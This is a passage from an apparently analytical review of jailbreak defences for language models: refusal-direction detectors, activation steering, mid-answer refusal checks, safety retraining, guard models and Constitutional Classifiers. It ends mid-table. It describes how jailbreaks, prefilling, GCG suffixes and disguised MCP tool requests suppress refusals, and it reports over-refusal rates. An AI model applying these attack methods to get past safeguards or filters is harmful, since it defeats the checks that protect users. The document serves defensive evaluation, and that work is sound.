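Goren and colleagues also built a detector from the refusal direction alone to see what each signal contributes. With this detector, malware requests still succeeded 89% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B but 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that Qwen's weak alignment makes simple refusal detection impractical.

Those two figures mostly reflect the undefended rates of 91% and 9%. The detector removed a larger share of successes on Llama, about four in nine compared with two in 91 on Qwen, but four prompts are weak evidence. Prompt injection is a better test because it succeeded about equally often on both undefended models. The detector didn't reduce its success on either model, with the rate going from 50% to 52% on Qwen and from 43% to 44% on Llama. Llama-3.1-8B is also sixteen times the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the comparison mixes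 family with size. The results for all nine models, shown in the table as the average success rate of the four attacks, help to separate the two.

| Model | No defence | Refusal direction only | Full AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 30 | 26 | 24 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 29 | 24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29 | 25 | 15 |
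| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60 | 60 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39 | 18 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 30 | 5 |

The detector worked best on the two smallest Llama models, so small size does not explain its failure on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Model family matters more, at least among small models. At 3 to 4 billion parameters, the detector removed about 70% of successful attacks on Llama, 55% on Qwen and 15% on Gemma. At 7 to 8 billion, it removed more on Qwen (20%) than on Llama (9%).

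Weak alignment doesn't fit the pattern well either. Gemma was easier to attack than Llama but harder than Qwen, and the detector helped it less than it helped the two larger Qwen models. On malware requests alone, the detector cut attack success from 32% to 0% on the 3B Qwen model and from 43% to 8% on the 7B model, but it had almost no effect on the other three attacks on the 7B model.

The threshold may explain part of the failure on the smallest Qwen. Goren and colleagues set AlignTree's threshold to maximise a score that combines precision P (the share of blocked prompts that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful prompts blocked):

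F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R), with β = 0.2

This choice of β strongly favours precision. A detector that never blocks a harmless prompt but misses 80% of harmful ones scores 0.87. One that catches 90% of harmful prompts, with one false alarm in every five blocks, scores 0.80. If the reduced detector's threshold was set in the same way, a noisy signal would have pushed it so high that the detector blocked almost nothing. The Qwen results are consistent with this, since no attack's success rate changed by more than two points.

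The small Qwen model's activations did contain usable information. A detector that combined several refusal directions from different layers and positions cut malware success from 91% to 29%, and full AlignTree cut it to 4%. The extra signals also recovered much of the protection against prompt injection on some models. Compared with the refusal direction alone, AlignTree cut injection success from 62% to 1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 44% to 18% on Llama-3.1-8B, but success stayed at about 55% on Gemma-3-4B.

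Adding signals sometimes weakened the defence. On the two smaller Llama models, the refusal direction alone let through less than half as many attacks as the full system. Straight boundaries also sometimes worked better than curved ones, and on Gemma-3-4B they reduced AlignTree's average attack success from 24% to 11%. With the support vector machines alone, attack success on that model was 4%, but they also refused every harmless question in all four test sets.

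Full AlignTree caused almost no extra refusals of harmless quiz questions on any model, but quiz questions are an easy test. XSTest would have been harder, but Goren and colleagues used it to train the random forest. They also trained on PAIR and AutoDAN examples other than those in the test, so the results on malware requests and prompt injection are better evidence of how AlignTree handles unfamiliar attacks.

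### Recognising harm without refusing

A detector built on the refusal direction treats signs of refusal as signs of harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model computes harmfulness and refusal as separate signals, at different points in the prompt. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

In a chat model's input, a few formatting markers follow the user's last word to show that the user has finished and the model should answer. When Zhao and colleagues left these markers out, refusals of harmful AdvBench requests fell from 100% to 85% on Llama 2, from 98% to 81% on Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% on Llama 3. Much of the refusal decision therefore seems to form at the markers, after the model has read the whole request.

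They then compared activations at the last word of the request with activations at the last marker, focusing on the model's mistakes. At the last word, harmful requests that the model answered resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused resembled other harmless ones. At the last marker, requests instead resembled others that had received the same response.

A difference of means at the last word gives a harmfulness direction. On Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap. Pushing activations along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show whether the directions have different effects. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests,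 pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

This result complicates Zheng and colleagues' earlier finding that open chat models already recognise harm without a safety prompt. They read activations at the last input token, where, if this result is right, a model mainly encodes whether it will refuse. Their conclusion may still be right, since Zhao and colleagues find signs that models recognise harm at other tokens in the prompt.

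A model could therefore recognise harm and still answer. Since safety training acts mainly on the start of an answer, a jailbreak can suppress the refusal there without changing how the model represents the request. Zhao and colleagues found that some GCG suffixes and jailbreak templates lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewrites sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too.

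The Latent Guard detector compares a request's activations at its last word with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. It caught all successful GCG prompts on Llama 2 and Qwen2, and 91% on Llama 3. It caught fewer persuasive prompts: 42% on Llama 2, 65% on Llama 3 and 75% on Qwen2. Of the plain harmful requests that each model had answered, it caught 94% on Llama 2, 59% on Llama 3 and 55% on Qwen2. The models therefore do have a separate harmfulness signal, but this measure of it misses many of the harmful requests they answer.

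Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals without removing its recognition of harm. After Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, it began to answer new ones, but its harmfulness signal hardly changed. They report that its refusal signal hardly changed either, even though its behaviour had changed a great deal. This is some evidence against the idea that the refusal signal determines whether the model refuses.

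### Steering each request by a different amount

If a model registers harm but answers anyway, a defence may only need to link recognition to refusal. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, do this by changing the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + λ_r · v_R + λ_c · v_C

The vector v_R pushes towards refusal and v_C towards answering. Older steering methods use one fixed strength for every input, which is too weak for some jailbreaks and too strong for many harmless requests. AdaSteer sets λ_r and λ_c separately for each request, using two directions:

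d_R = (average of refused harmful requests) − (average of answered harmful requests)

d_H = (average of answered harmless requests) − (average of answered harmful requests)

The first direction separates requests the model refused from those it answered, with harm held constant, and the second separates harmful from harmless requests among those it answered. The strength of each push is a linear function of the request's position along one direction, so a request further from refusal is pushed harder towards refusal, and a more harmless-looking one is pushed harder towards an answer. On Llama 3.1, AutoDAN prompts received average strengths of 0.22 towards refusal and 0.03 towards answering, while safe XSTest questions received 0.08 and 0.32.

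The AdaSteer paper's results on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 are not independent of the comparison by Dang and colleagues in the previous section. The averages for AdaSteer and the six other published defences match to within about a percentage point, so Dang and colleagues probably reused the published results. (The 38% of attacks blocked by undefended Llama 3.1 is probably an error, as the seven attack results behind it in the AdaSteer paper average 45%.)

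The next table shows what the push towards answering adds. Each cell gives the percentage with full AdaSteer, then without v_C.

| Model | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 → 92 | 98 → 74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 → 93 | 91 → 80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86 → 92 | 93 → 90 |

Without that push, AdaSteer blocked about as many attacks or more, but it refused many more harmless requests on Llama and Qwen, and slightly more on Gemma. A simpler variant, which replaced v_C with the reversed refusal vector, did better on Gemma, blocking 91% of attacks and answering 97% of harmless requests. According to the published formula, v_C is itself a rescaled version of the refusal direction, so the harmfulness direction matters mainly for setting the strength of the push.

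AdaSteer's subtitle describes the aligned model itself as the defender, and all three models count as aligned in the paper. The method also needs a model that already refuses some harmful requests, because the first half of d_R is an average over those refusals.

### Restarting the judgement in the middle of an answer

To counter prefilling attacks, *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) makes a model decide again, partway through its answer, whether to refuse. At regular intervals, the system copies the unfinished conversation and ends the copy with the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. In the "rethinking" version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens in the copy. If they contain a refusal, the system stops the original answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues its answer.

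Zhang and colleagues state that how well rethinking works depends on the model's own alignment. On most well-aligned models, it produced a refusal more than 95% of the time, even after long harmful prefills. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill without rethinking, but more than 95% of the time with it, even after 500 tokens. Rethinking worked less well on a DeepSeek reasoning model distilled into Qwen 7B.

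The second version is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at the inserted markers without generating text. It caught nearly 100% of harmful prefilled answers on every open model tested, including the DeepSeek model. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that DeepSeek has a strong innate sense of harm that its answers don't show. But they trained the probe on 30,000 labelled conversations, so part of the judgement came from the labels. All the models were chat or reasoning models, so the experiments can't show whether the signal comes from safety training or would be present in any capable language model.

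On Gemma-2-9B, the undefended model refused at most 1.3% of the time after a 500-token harmful prefill. Across four test sets, rethinking raised this to between 79% and 94%, self-examination to between 95% and 99%, and the probe to at least 99.7%. Rethinking flagged 6% of the safe XSTest questions, self-examination 21% and the probe 0.4%. These rates cover only the checks' alarms, and users would still get Gemma's own refusals, which it gave to 14% of the questions.

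Self-examination was much more accurate here than on most of the models in the AlignTree tests. One likely reason is that 500 tokens of openly harmful text are easy to judge. Zhang and colleagues found that the markers' activations barely separated harmful from harmless conversations at the start of an answer, but separated them better as the answer grew. However, if the check waits for more text, some harmful text may reach the user before the check stops it.

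The probe also kept working after fine-tuning. Deep alignment is an earlier method that trains a model to refuse partway through an answer. With 100-token prefills, its refusal rate on Gemma-2 fell from about 90% to 10% after 50 steps of training on ordinary instructions. The probe still caught over 99% after 1,000 steps. After training on harmful answers, it caught about 90% on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama 2.

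### Training on a model's most confident answers

*Safety Instincts*, by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), uses a model's judgement to change its built-in safety permanently. The signal is entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token:

H = −Σ P(v) · log P(v)

The sum runs over every possible token v. If only two tokens are possible, the entropy H is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.33 when one has a probability of 90%. On 1,000 jailbreak attempts, all four models tested had lower average entropy when they refused than when they gave harmful answers.

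The training method samples several answers to each prompt, rewards those with lower entropy than the rest, and limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour. It used 15,000 prompts, none labelled as harmful or harmless. The last two columns show the average percentage blocked across 20 kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Entropy, safe answers | Entropy, harmful answers | Blocked before | Blocked after |
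|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 84.3 | 99.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 84.7 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 82.8 | 99.9 |

Rewarding high entropy instead cut the share of attacks blocked to 72% on Llama-3.1-8B and 76% on Qwen2.5-3B, while random rewards changed little, so the improvement came from rewarding confidence. The trained Llama models also resisted attacks tailored to them better than the Qwen models did. Against an attack that searches randomly for effective suffixes, both Llama models blocked every attempt, while the Qwen models blocked between 71% and 89%.

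Safe and harmful answers overlap a lot in entropy, even though their averages differ. If entropy is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a randomly chosen harmful answer from Llama-3.2-3B would be more confident than a randomly chosen refusal about a third of the time. The method explicitly starts from an aligned model, which is necessary because the reward includes no measure of harm. A model that complied with harmful requests more confidently than it refused them would learn to comply more often.

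For the same reason, the method could teach a model to refuse harmless requests, because a stock refusal is a low-entropy answer to almost anything. Scores on maths, coding and general reasoning mostly held steady or rose, but those tests contain few questions that look dangerous. When training continued after safety scores had levelled off, the model sometimes refused harmless questions. Shen and colleagues warn that pushing entropy too low causes over-refusal, and recommend stopping training early or limiting changes to the model more tightly.

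## One model with more and less safety training

Vicuna and Qwen3 differ in training data, architecture and general ability as well as in safety training. If a defence works on one and fails on the other, any of these differences could be the reason. A fairer test is to give copies of one model different amounts of safety training, then add the same defence to each.

The version with more safety training will usually end up safer with the defence, but it was also safer without it. To see whether the training makes the defence itself more effective, researchers have to compare the two gains:

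interaction = (R_more,def − R_more) − (R_less,def − R_less)

R is the share of harmful requests that a version refuses. "More" and "less" refer to its safety training, and "def" means the defence is in place. The result is zero if the defence adds the same amount to both versions, and positive if it adds more to the safer one. It can be negative simply because the safer version has little room to improve.

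### Llama 3.1 and an "unaligned" counterpart

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) tests three defences on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which it calls aligned, and on dolphin-2.9.1-llama-3-8b, which it calls unaligned. Dolphin's name suggests that its developers started from Llama 3, the predecessor of Llama 3.1. If so, the two models differ in base model as well as fine-tuning.

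The first defence removes web links and known jailbreak phrases from the prompt, swaps some words for synonyms, and compares the result with known unsafe prompts. The closer the match, the stricter the system prompt it gives the model. The second defence steers activations in selected layers towards words typical of refusals and away from words typical of harmful answers. The third uses two agents, one to rewrite the request and one to decide whether to release the model's answer. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, without and then with each defence.

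| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt defence | 36 → 28 | 60 → 55 |
| Steering | 38.5 → 31.5 | 52 → 29.5 |
| Rewriting and judging agents | about 33 → 0 | 0 with the defence |

The prompt defence helped the aligned model slightly more, removing 22% of successful attacks on Llama 3.1 and 8% on Dolphin, as one would expect from a defence that relies on the model to follow a stricter instruction. Steering helped Dolphin more, removing 43% of successful attacks on it and 18% on Llama 3.1. The interaction is about +3 percentage points for the prompt defence and −15.5 for steering.

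Wong and colleagues conclude that the aligned model was safer with every defence and that alignment makes added defences more effective. Their figures contradict the first claim, because Dolphin was slightly safer than Llama 3.1 with steering, and the agents cut both models' attack success rates to zero. Only the prompt defence results support the second claim, and the support is weak because undefended Dolphin's attack success rate differed by eight points between two experiments (60% and 52%), while the prompt defence lowered it by five.

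The paper gives no over-refusal rates, although its test prompts included safe questions from XSTest. The omission matters most for the agents, because a judge that rejected every answer would also reduce attack success to zero. The judge was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In the AlignTree tests, self-examination by a similarly small Qwen model blocked many harmless questions.

### Three versions of five models

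*Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. MCP, the model context protocol, is an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Halloran studied requests that describe a harmful action, such as adding an access key to a configuration file, in friendly words. Models that refuse a request containing "hack" or "steal" may carry out the same action when those words are missing.

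Halloran took five released chat models and trained one copy of each with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and another with SafeDPO, which also uses labels marking answers as safe or unsafe. In the training data, the preferred answer was a refusal for 1,035 disguised attacks and the correct tool call for 1,035 harmless requests. Each version then answered each of 115 new attacks ten times.

Halloran added two defences to these versions. RAG-Pref searches the training data for the preferred and rejected answers closest to the request. It puts them in the system prompt and tells the model to follow the first kind and avoid the second. OPAD changes the token probabilities instead. For the first token y of an answer to request x, its rule is

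P(y) ∝ p(y | x, c) · [p(y | x, c) / p(y | x)]^(1/β)

where c is an added instruction and β sets the strength. OPAD therefore exaggerates whatever difference the instruction makes. The table shows the percentage of attacks refused by the released version, the DPO version and the SafeDPO version, in that order.

| Model | No defence | OPAD | RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 / 45 / 47 | incompatible | 63 / 74 / 75 |
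| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 / 43 / 45 | 43 / 47 / 37 | 95 / 97 / 97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 / 31 / 40 | 59 / 61 / 66 | 28 / 58 / 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 / 15 / 13 | 44 / 47 / 45 | 59 / 59 / 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16 / 18 / 19 | 41 / 44 / 46 | 64 / 68 / 64 |

The extra training hardly changed the two DeepSeek models, so only the other three show what happens when built-in safety increases.

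RAG-Pref raised refusals 2.8-fold on average, measured against each version's own rate without a defence. On that basis, the average increase was about 3.0-fold for the released versions, 2.7-fold with DPO and 2.8-fold with SafeDPO. Halloran also reports increases of 3.0-, 3.5- and 3.9-fold for these groups, but measures all three against the undefended released model. The last two figures therefore include the gain from safety training, and do not by themselves show that training strengthens the defence.

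The threshold picture gives much the same answer. If refusal scores follow a normal curve, RAG-Pref shifted them by about 2.0 standard deviations on every version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.7 to 0.8 on every version of Gemma. The defence worked much better on Llama than on Gemma, but extra safety training barely changed its effect on either. (The estimates for Llama-3.1-8B are rough, because refusal rates of 95% to 97% leave few failures to count.)

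Llama-3.2-1B is the exception. RAG-Pref added 13 points to the released version, 27 to the DPO version and 48 to the SafeDPO version, so the gain was 35 points larger with SafeDPO than in the released version. In one example, a user asks the model to look through log files for "useful credential hints". Without a defence, the released and DPO versions both agreed to help. With RAG-Pref, the released version hesitated but still offered to help, while the DPO version refused. Halloran describes RAG-Pref as a reminder of what the model learned in training, which fits this model. It fits the larger Llama less well, whose released version refused 95% of attacks with RAG-Pref and no extra training.

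OPAD shows the opposite pattern on Llama-3.1-8B. It raised refusals by 8 points on the released version and 4 on the DPO version, but lowered them by 8 on the SafeDPO version. It raised refusals on the other eleven versions it could run on. As with SafeDecoding on Qwen3, a ceiling cannot explain the drop, because the SafeDPO version still complied with more than half of the attacks.

The drop may have happened because the instruction made refusal less likely and OPAD's formula amplified that effect. Suppose a model refuses half the time without the instruction and 40% of the time with it. If the first word can only be a refusing or a complying one and β is 1, OPAD lowers the refusal probability further, to about 31%. Halloran describes OPAD's instruction as one about helpfulness, which could reduce refusals in a model that had just learned to refuse tool requests. Halloran doesn't test this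 explanation, and with only 115 attacks and one training run per version, some of the drop could be due to chance.

The experiment has no over-refusal figures for tool requests, because all the harmless requests went into training and the test set contains only attacks. Halloran shows that RAG-Pref improves general answers on two standard tests, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. But in those tests it retrieved examples from a general preference dataset, not the refusals it used against attacks, so the results can't show whether those refusals would make a model reject ordinary requests to read or edit a file.

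### How later training weakens built-in safety

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that further training can weaken alignment, whether that alignment came from supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In their 32-model study, Li and colleagues look for such losses in released models. One example is the sharp rise in harmful responses from Llama 3.1 70B after distillation on reasoning data.

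The study concludes that distillation systematically weakens safety, but its results depend on the attack. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests in many forms, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses 16% of the time when the prompt ended with text urging it to comply, compared with 9% for DeepSeek's distilled version. When the same text opened the model's answer, an attack called prefilling, the rates were 36% and 37%. Li and colleagues rank models by their worst result across such attacks, so prefilling strongly influences the ranking. Some distilled models also started from base models that had no chat training and therefore had little built-in safety to lose.

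Training a model to reason can also change its safety. Li and colleagues compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-Next, which share a base model. They found that the reasoning version was more vulnerable when no attack was added but resisted prefilling better. The ordinary version of Ministral-3-14B was consistently safer than the reasoning version.

Part of the apparent loss comes from counting harmful text in the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues tested four models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights. On SORRY-Bench, their average rate of unsafe responses was 9.3% with reasoning off and 16.3% with it on. The rate with reasoning on falls to 10.8% when only final answers are counted.

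These comparisons measure changes in built-in safety but not how an added defence performs afterwards. Halloran's results provide limited evidence on this from two Llama models of the same size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused 14% of the disguised attacks, against 35% for Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. The distilled model, which had weaker built-in safety, gained less than the instruct model from RAG-Pref (45 points against 60) but more from OPAD (30 against 8).

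### More safety training for models that already refuse

Further safety training can make a model refuse too much, as VLGuard did with LLaVA. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation*, compared eight ways of retraining Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both already chat models. The table shows five of them, leaving out one that had almost no effect on Mistral and two whose averages for Mistral conflict with the paper's detailed results. Each cell gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the average percentage of harmless requests refused.

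| Further training | How it works | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47 / 20 | 18 / 45 |
| DPO | Makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones | 20 / 18 | 6 / 58 |
| Task arithmetic | Edits the weights using changes learned in other training | 15 / 62 | 5 / 65 |
| Circuit breakers | Moves activations for harmful content away from their old values | 9 / 37 | 9 / 47 |
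| RepBlend | Adds further constraints to circuit breakers | 2 / 80 | 4 / 82 |
| MOSR | Gives less weight to harmful examples that resemble harmless ones | 8 / 29 | 8 / 26 |

DPO made Mistral much safer and slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 already refused 45% of the harmless requests, and DPO raised that rate by 12 percentage points. Circuit breakers raised the rate by 17 points on Mistral but only 1 on Llama 3, so a defence doesn't always increase refusals of harmless requests more in the model that was more cautious to begin with.

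On Llama 3, circuit breakers mostly helped against a single attack. They reduced the success rate of CompletingAttack, which leaves out the chat formatting markers, from 43.5% to 0.5%. Across six other sets of attacks, which need no access to the model's internals, they reduced the average success rate only from 18.4% to 16.4%. On Mistral, that average fell from 43.2% to 15.1%.

Some of the refusals may also be broken answers, because Zhang and colleagues counted repeated meaningless text as a refusal. Retraining can damage a model in other ways too. DPO lowered Llama 3's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 64% to 38%.

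MOSR, the paper's own method, was the only one in the table that reduced both kinds of error on Llama 3. It first averages the activations of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, giving a vector H. It then compares each harmful training example x_i with that average:

w_i = softmax(−cos(F(x_i), H) / T)

F(x_i) is the example's activation, cos is cosine similarity, and T controls how unequal the weights are. The softmax makes the weights in each batch add up to one. Examples that closely resemble the harmless requests get less weight, so the requests where a mistake is most likely have less effect on training. MOSR also places a few harmful words before each refusal in the training data, which weakens the model's tendency to refuse at the first word.

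Zhang and colleagues designed MOSR after finding that a classifier trained on models' activations labelled wrongly refused requests as harmful. They infer that the models represent these requests as harmful. But the models had refused all the harmful examples and answered all the ordinary harmless ones, so the classifier could have learned to detect refusal rather than harmfulness. They also took the activations from the last input token, where Zhao and colleagues found that models mainly represent whether they will refuse. MOSR's results don't depend on which explanation is right.

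In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried to spread a model's safety behaviour over more of its network. They find the neurons that matter most for refusals and switch off more and more of them while training the model with DPO, so the model has to learn to refuse using other neurons. After training, they switch the original neurons back on. The next table shows the average success rate of ten kinds of disguised request, and the percentage of 100 safe XSTest questions refused, before and after this training.

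| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 42 → 13 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48 → 18 | 5 → 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53 → 33 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69 → 27 | 3 → 1 |

All four models had already been through safety training, but each still had plenty of room to improve against these attacks. The over-refusal results are less convincing because the training data included the other 150 safe questions from XSTest, which are very similar to the test questions, and because the changes amount to at most four questions.

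Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also ran a control on Gemma, repeating the DPO training without switching off any neurons. They then attacked each version by removing its safety neurons and scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The score was 0.71 for the original model, 0.52 for the control and 0.23 for the full method. The control refused 7% of the safe questions and the full method 4%, although they write that the control refused fewer. These results are good evidence that switching off neurons during training helps against that attack. They did not test the control on the disguised requests, so ordinary DPO may account for much of the improvement in the table.

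### What a clean experiment would need

The retraining studies support a causal claim about built-in safety, because they compare each model with a retrained copy of itself. But none of them adds the same outside defence before and after retraining, so they don't show how built-in safety changes the effect of an outside defence. Halloran does make this comparison, but only with narrow safety training on the same kind of attack as the test. Halloran also didn't test a copy fine-tuned on unrelated data, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning of any kind would change how a model responds to RAG-Pref or OPAD.

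A cleaner experiment would have these features:

1. Every copy starts from the same base model and gets the same general chat training.
2. The copies differ only in how much safety data they see. Harmless examples replace the missing safety data, so that the total amount of training stays the same, and each amount gets several training runs.
3. Some copies learn to refuse more of everything, while others learn to tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones. This separates refusal tendency from separation.
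4. Each copy faces the same tests with no defence and with each of several defences, whose settings stay fixed.
5. The tests include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look dangerous, none of them close to the training data. Some attacks must succeed often enough on every copy to avoid a ceiling effect.

If safety reminders fail because built-in safety is weak, a reminder should shift refusal scores further as the amount of safety data grows, and the shift should be larger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. FalseReject covers part of the first two steps, since it fine-tuned copies of the same base model, Llama 3 8B, on different data, but it did not test added defences on those copies.

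## Separate filters around weakly and strongly aligned models

RAG-Pref and OPAD both act through the model they protect. A separate filter has its own training, so it can block a harmful exchange whether or not the model would have refused. A perfect filter would protect even a model with no safety training. Developers can also update a filter without retraining the model, and put one filter around several models. If filters work this independently in practice, a model's built-in safety should matter much less once it has a good filter.

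### How a guard model filters

A guard model is usually a language model fine-tuned to classify text. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B is a recent open example. In input filtering, the guard checks the user's request and passes only unflagged requests to the main model. In output filtering, the guard checks the answer, often together with the request, and blocks it if it looks harmful. Output filtering can catch attacks that disguise the request, because a useful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form. It also uses more compute, because the main model has to generate an answer before the guard can block it.

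A good guard model can do a lot to protect a model that is easy to attack. In tests of seven safeguards, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that fluently worded attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no defence and 3% with an 8-billion-parameter guard model. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. One of these five, which looks for improbable strings of text, left the rate at 72%, probably because fluent attacks contain few such strings.

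The same study shows that a judge model's built-in safety can distort a test. The judge, which graded the answers, refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have made most of the weaker safeguards look 7 to 9 points better than they were. It would not have changed the guard model's result, because the guard blocked nearly all of these attacks before anything reached the judge.

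Guard models may do much worse on attacks unlike those in their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public test sets to 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had been in the guards' training data. Two other guards sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying it. Because a guard is itself a model that can fail in these ways, adding one doesn't remove the need for a well-trained model.

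### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of filters around its own models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted content. A language model generates example conversations from the list, and the researchers fine-tune other models on these conversations to act as filters. One filter checks the request. Another scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

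The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 180 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No jailbreak they reported got it to answer all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is far too much for a real product.

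Sharma and colleagues then ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts on several set-ups:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model trained only to be helpful | about 16% |
| Safety-trained model | about 14% |
| Safety-trained model with input filter | 2% |
| Safety-trained model with both filters | 0.5% |

Safety training removed about an eighth of the successful attacks, and the two filters removed 96% of the rest. The comparison has no result for the helpful-only model with filters, so it can only suggest that a filter makes built-in safety unimportant. If the filters caught the same share of that model's harmful answers, attack success would be about 0.6%, hardly worse than the safety-trained model's 0.5% with filters. The choice of prompts also makes the model's contribution look smaller, because the testers were trying to get past filters and many reworded their questions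 so heavily that even the helpful-only model rarely gave an answer that counted as harmful.

The researchers next built practical filters, which covered only chemical weapons and guarded a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filters cut the success rate of new jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also made the system 23.7% more expensive to run.

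The extra refusals were much more common near the restricted topic. Claude itself refused 3.6% of 1,000 harmless chemistry queries from users, and the filters blocked a further 3.4%. The filters wrongly flagged 26% of very hard chemistry questions from a test called GPQA, compared with 1.5% on an easier test. These higher rates barely affect the average over all traffic, because few users ask about chemistry.

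A narrow filter gives no protection outside its topic. Sharma and colleagues did not train these filters to recognise other harmful requests, such as help with planning a bank robbery. The outcome of those requests still depends on the model's built-in safety unless the developer adds another defence.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) present the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that an answer can look harmless alone but harmful next to the request, for instance when it uses an agreed code word for a chemical. Their "exchange classifier" therefore evaluates the answer together with the request. To save compute, the final system first runs a probe on the main model's activations. Only exchanges that the probe flags, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a larger separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether they are blocked.

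The next table compares four versions. High-risk attacks are jailbreaks that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with the answers at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards. Costs are relative to the first version.

| Filter | Model guarded | High-risk attacks found | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
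| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system uses much less compute than the first, but it is less certain that it is safer. If it were no safer, testers would find an average of about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about one time in nine. These figures count attacks found per query, so they can't be compared with the attack success rates from 2025. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but that figure came from different filters. The first version in the table had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so refusals fell by about a third.

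The guarded model changes along with the filter, which could affect the results. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little between the first two versions, because the 2025 paper showed that a system's resistance depends mainly on its filter. That is plausible for such strong filters, but the 2025 paper did not vary the model while keeping the filters in place. The final system is also less separate from its model than the earlier systems were, because a probe trained on one model's activations won't normally work on another's.

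### What the main model still contributes

Two formulas show how the layers combine. Let a be the share of attacks that get a harmful answer from the unfiltered model, and m the share of those answers that the filter misses. Let r be the share of harmless requests the model refuses, and b the share of the remaining harmless exchanges that the filter blocks. Then

attack success with the filter = a · m

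over-refusal with the filter = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − b)

Suppose that a filter misses 10% of harmful exchanges and blocks 3% of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of the model's. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Weakly aligned model | Strongly aligned model |
|---|---|---|
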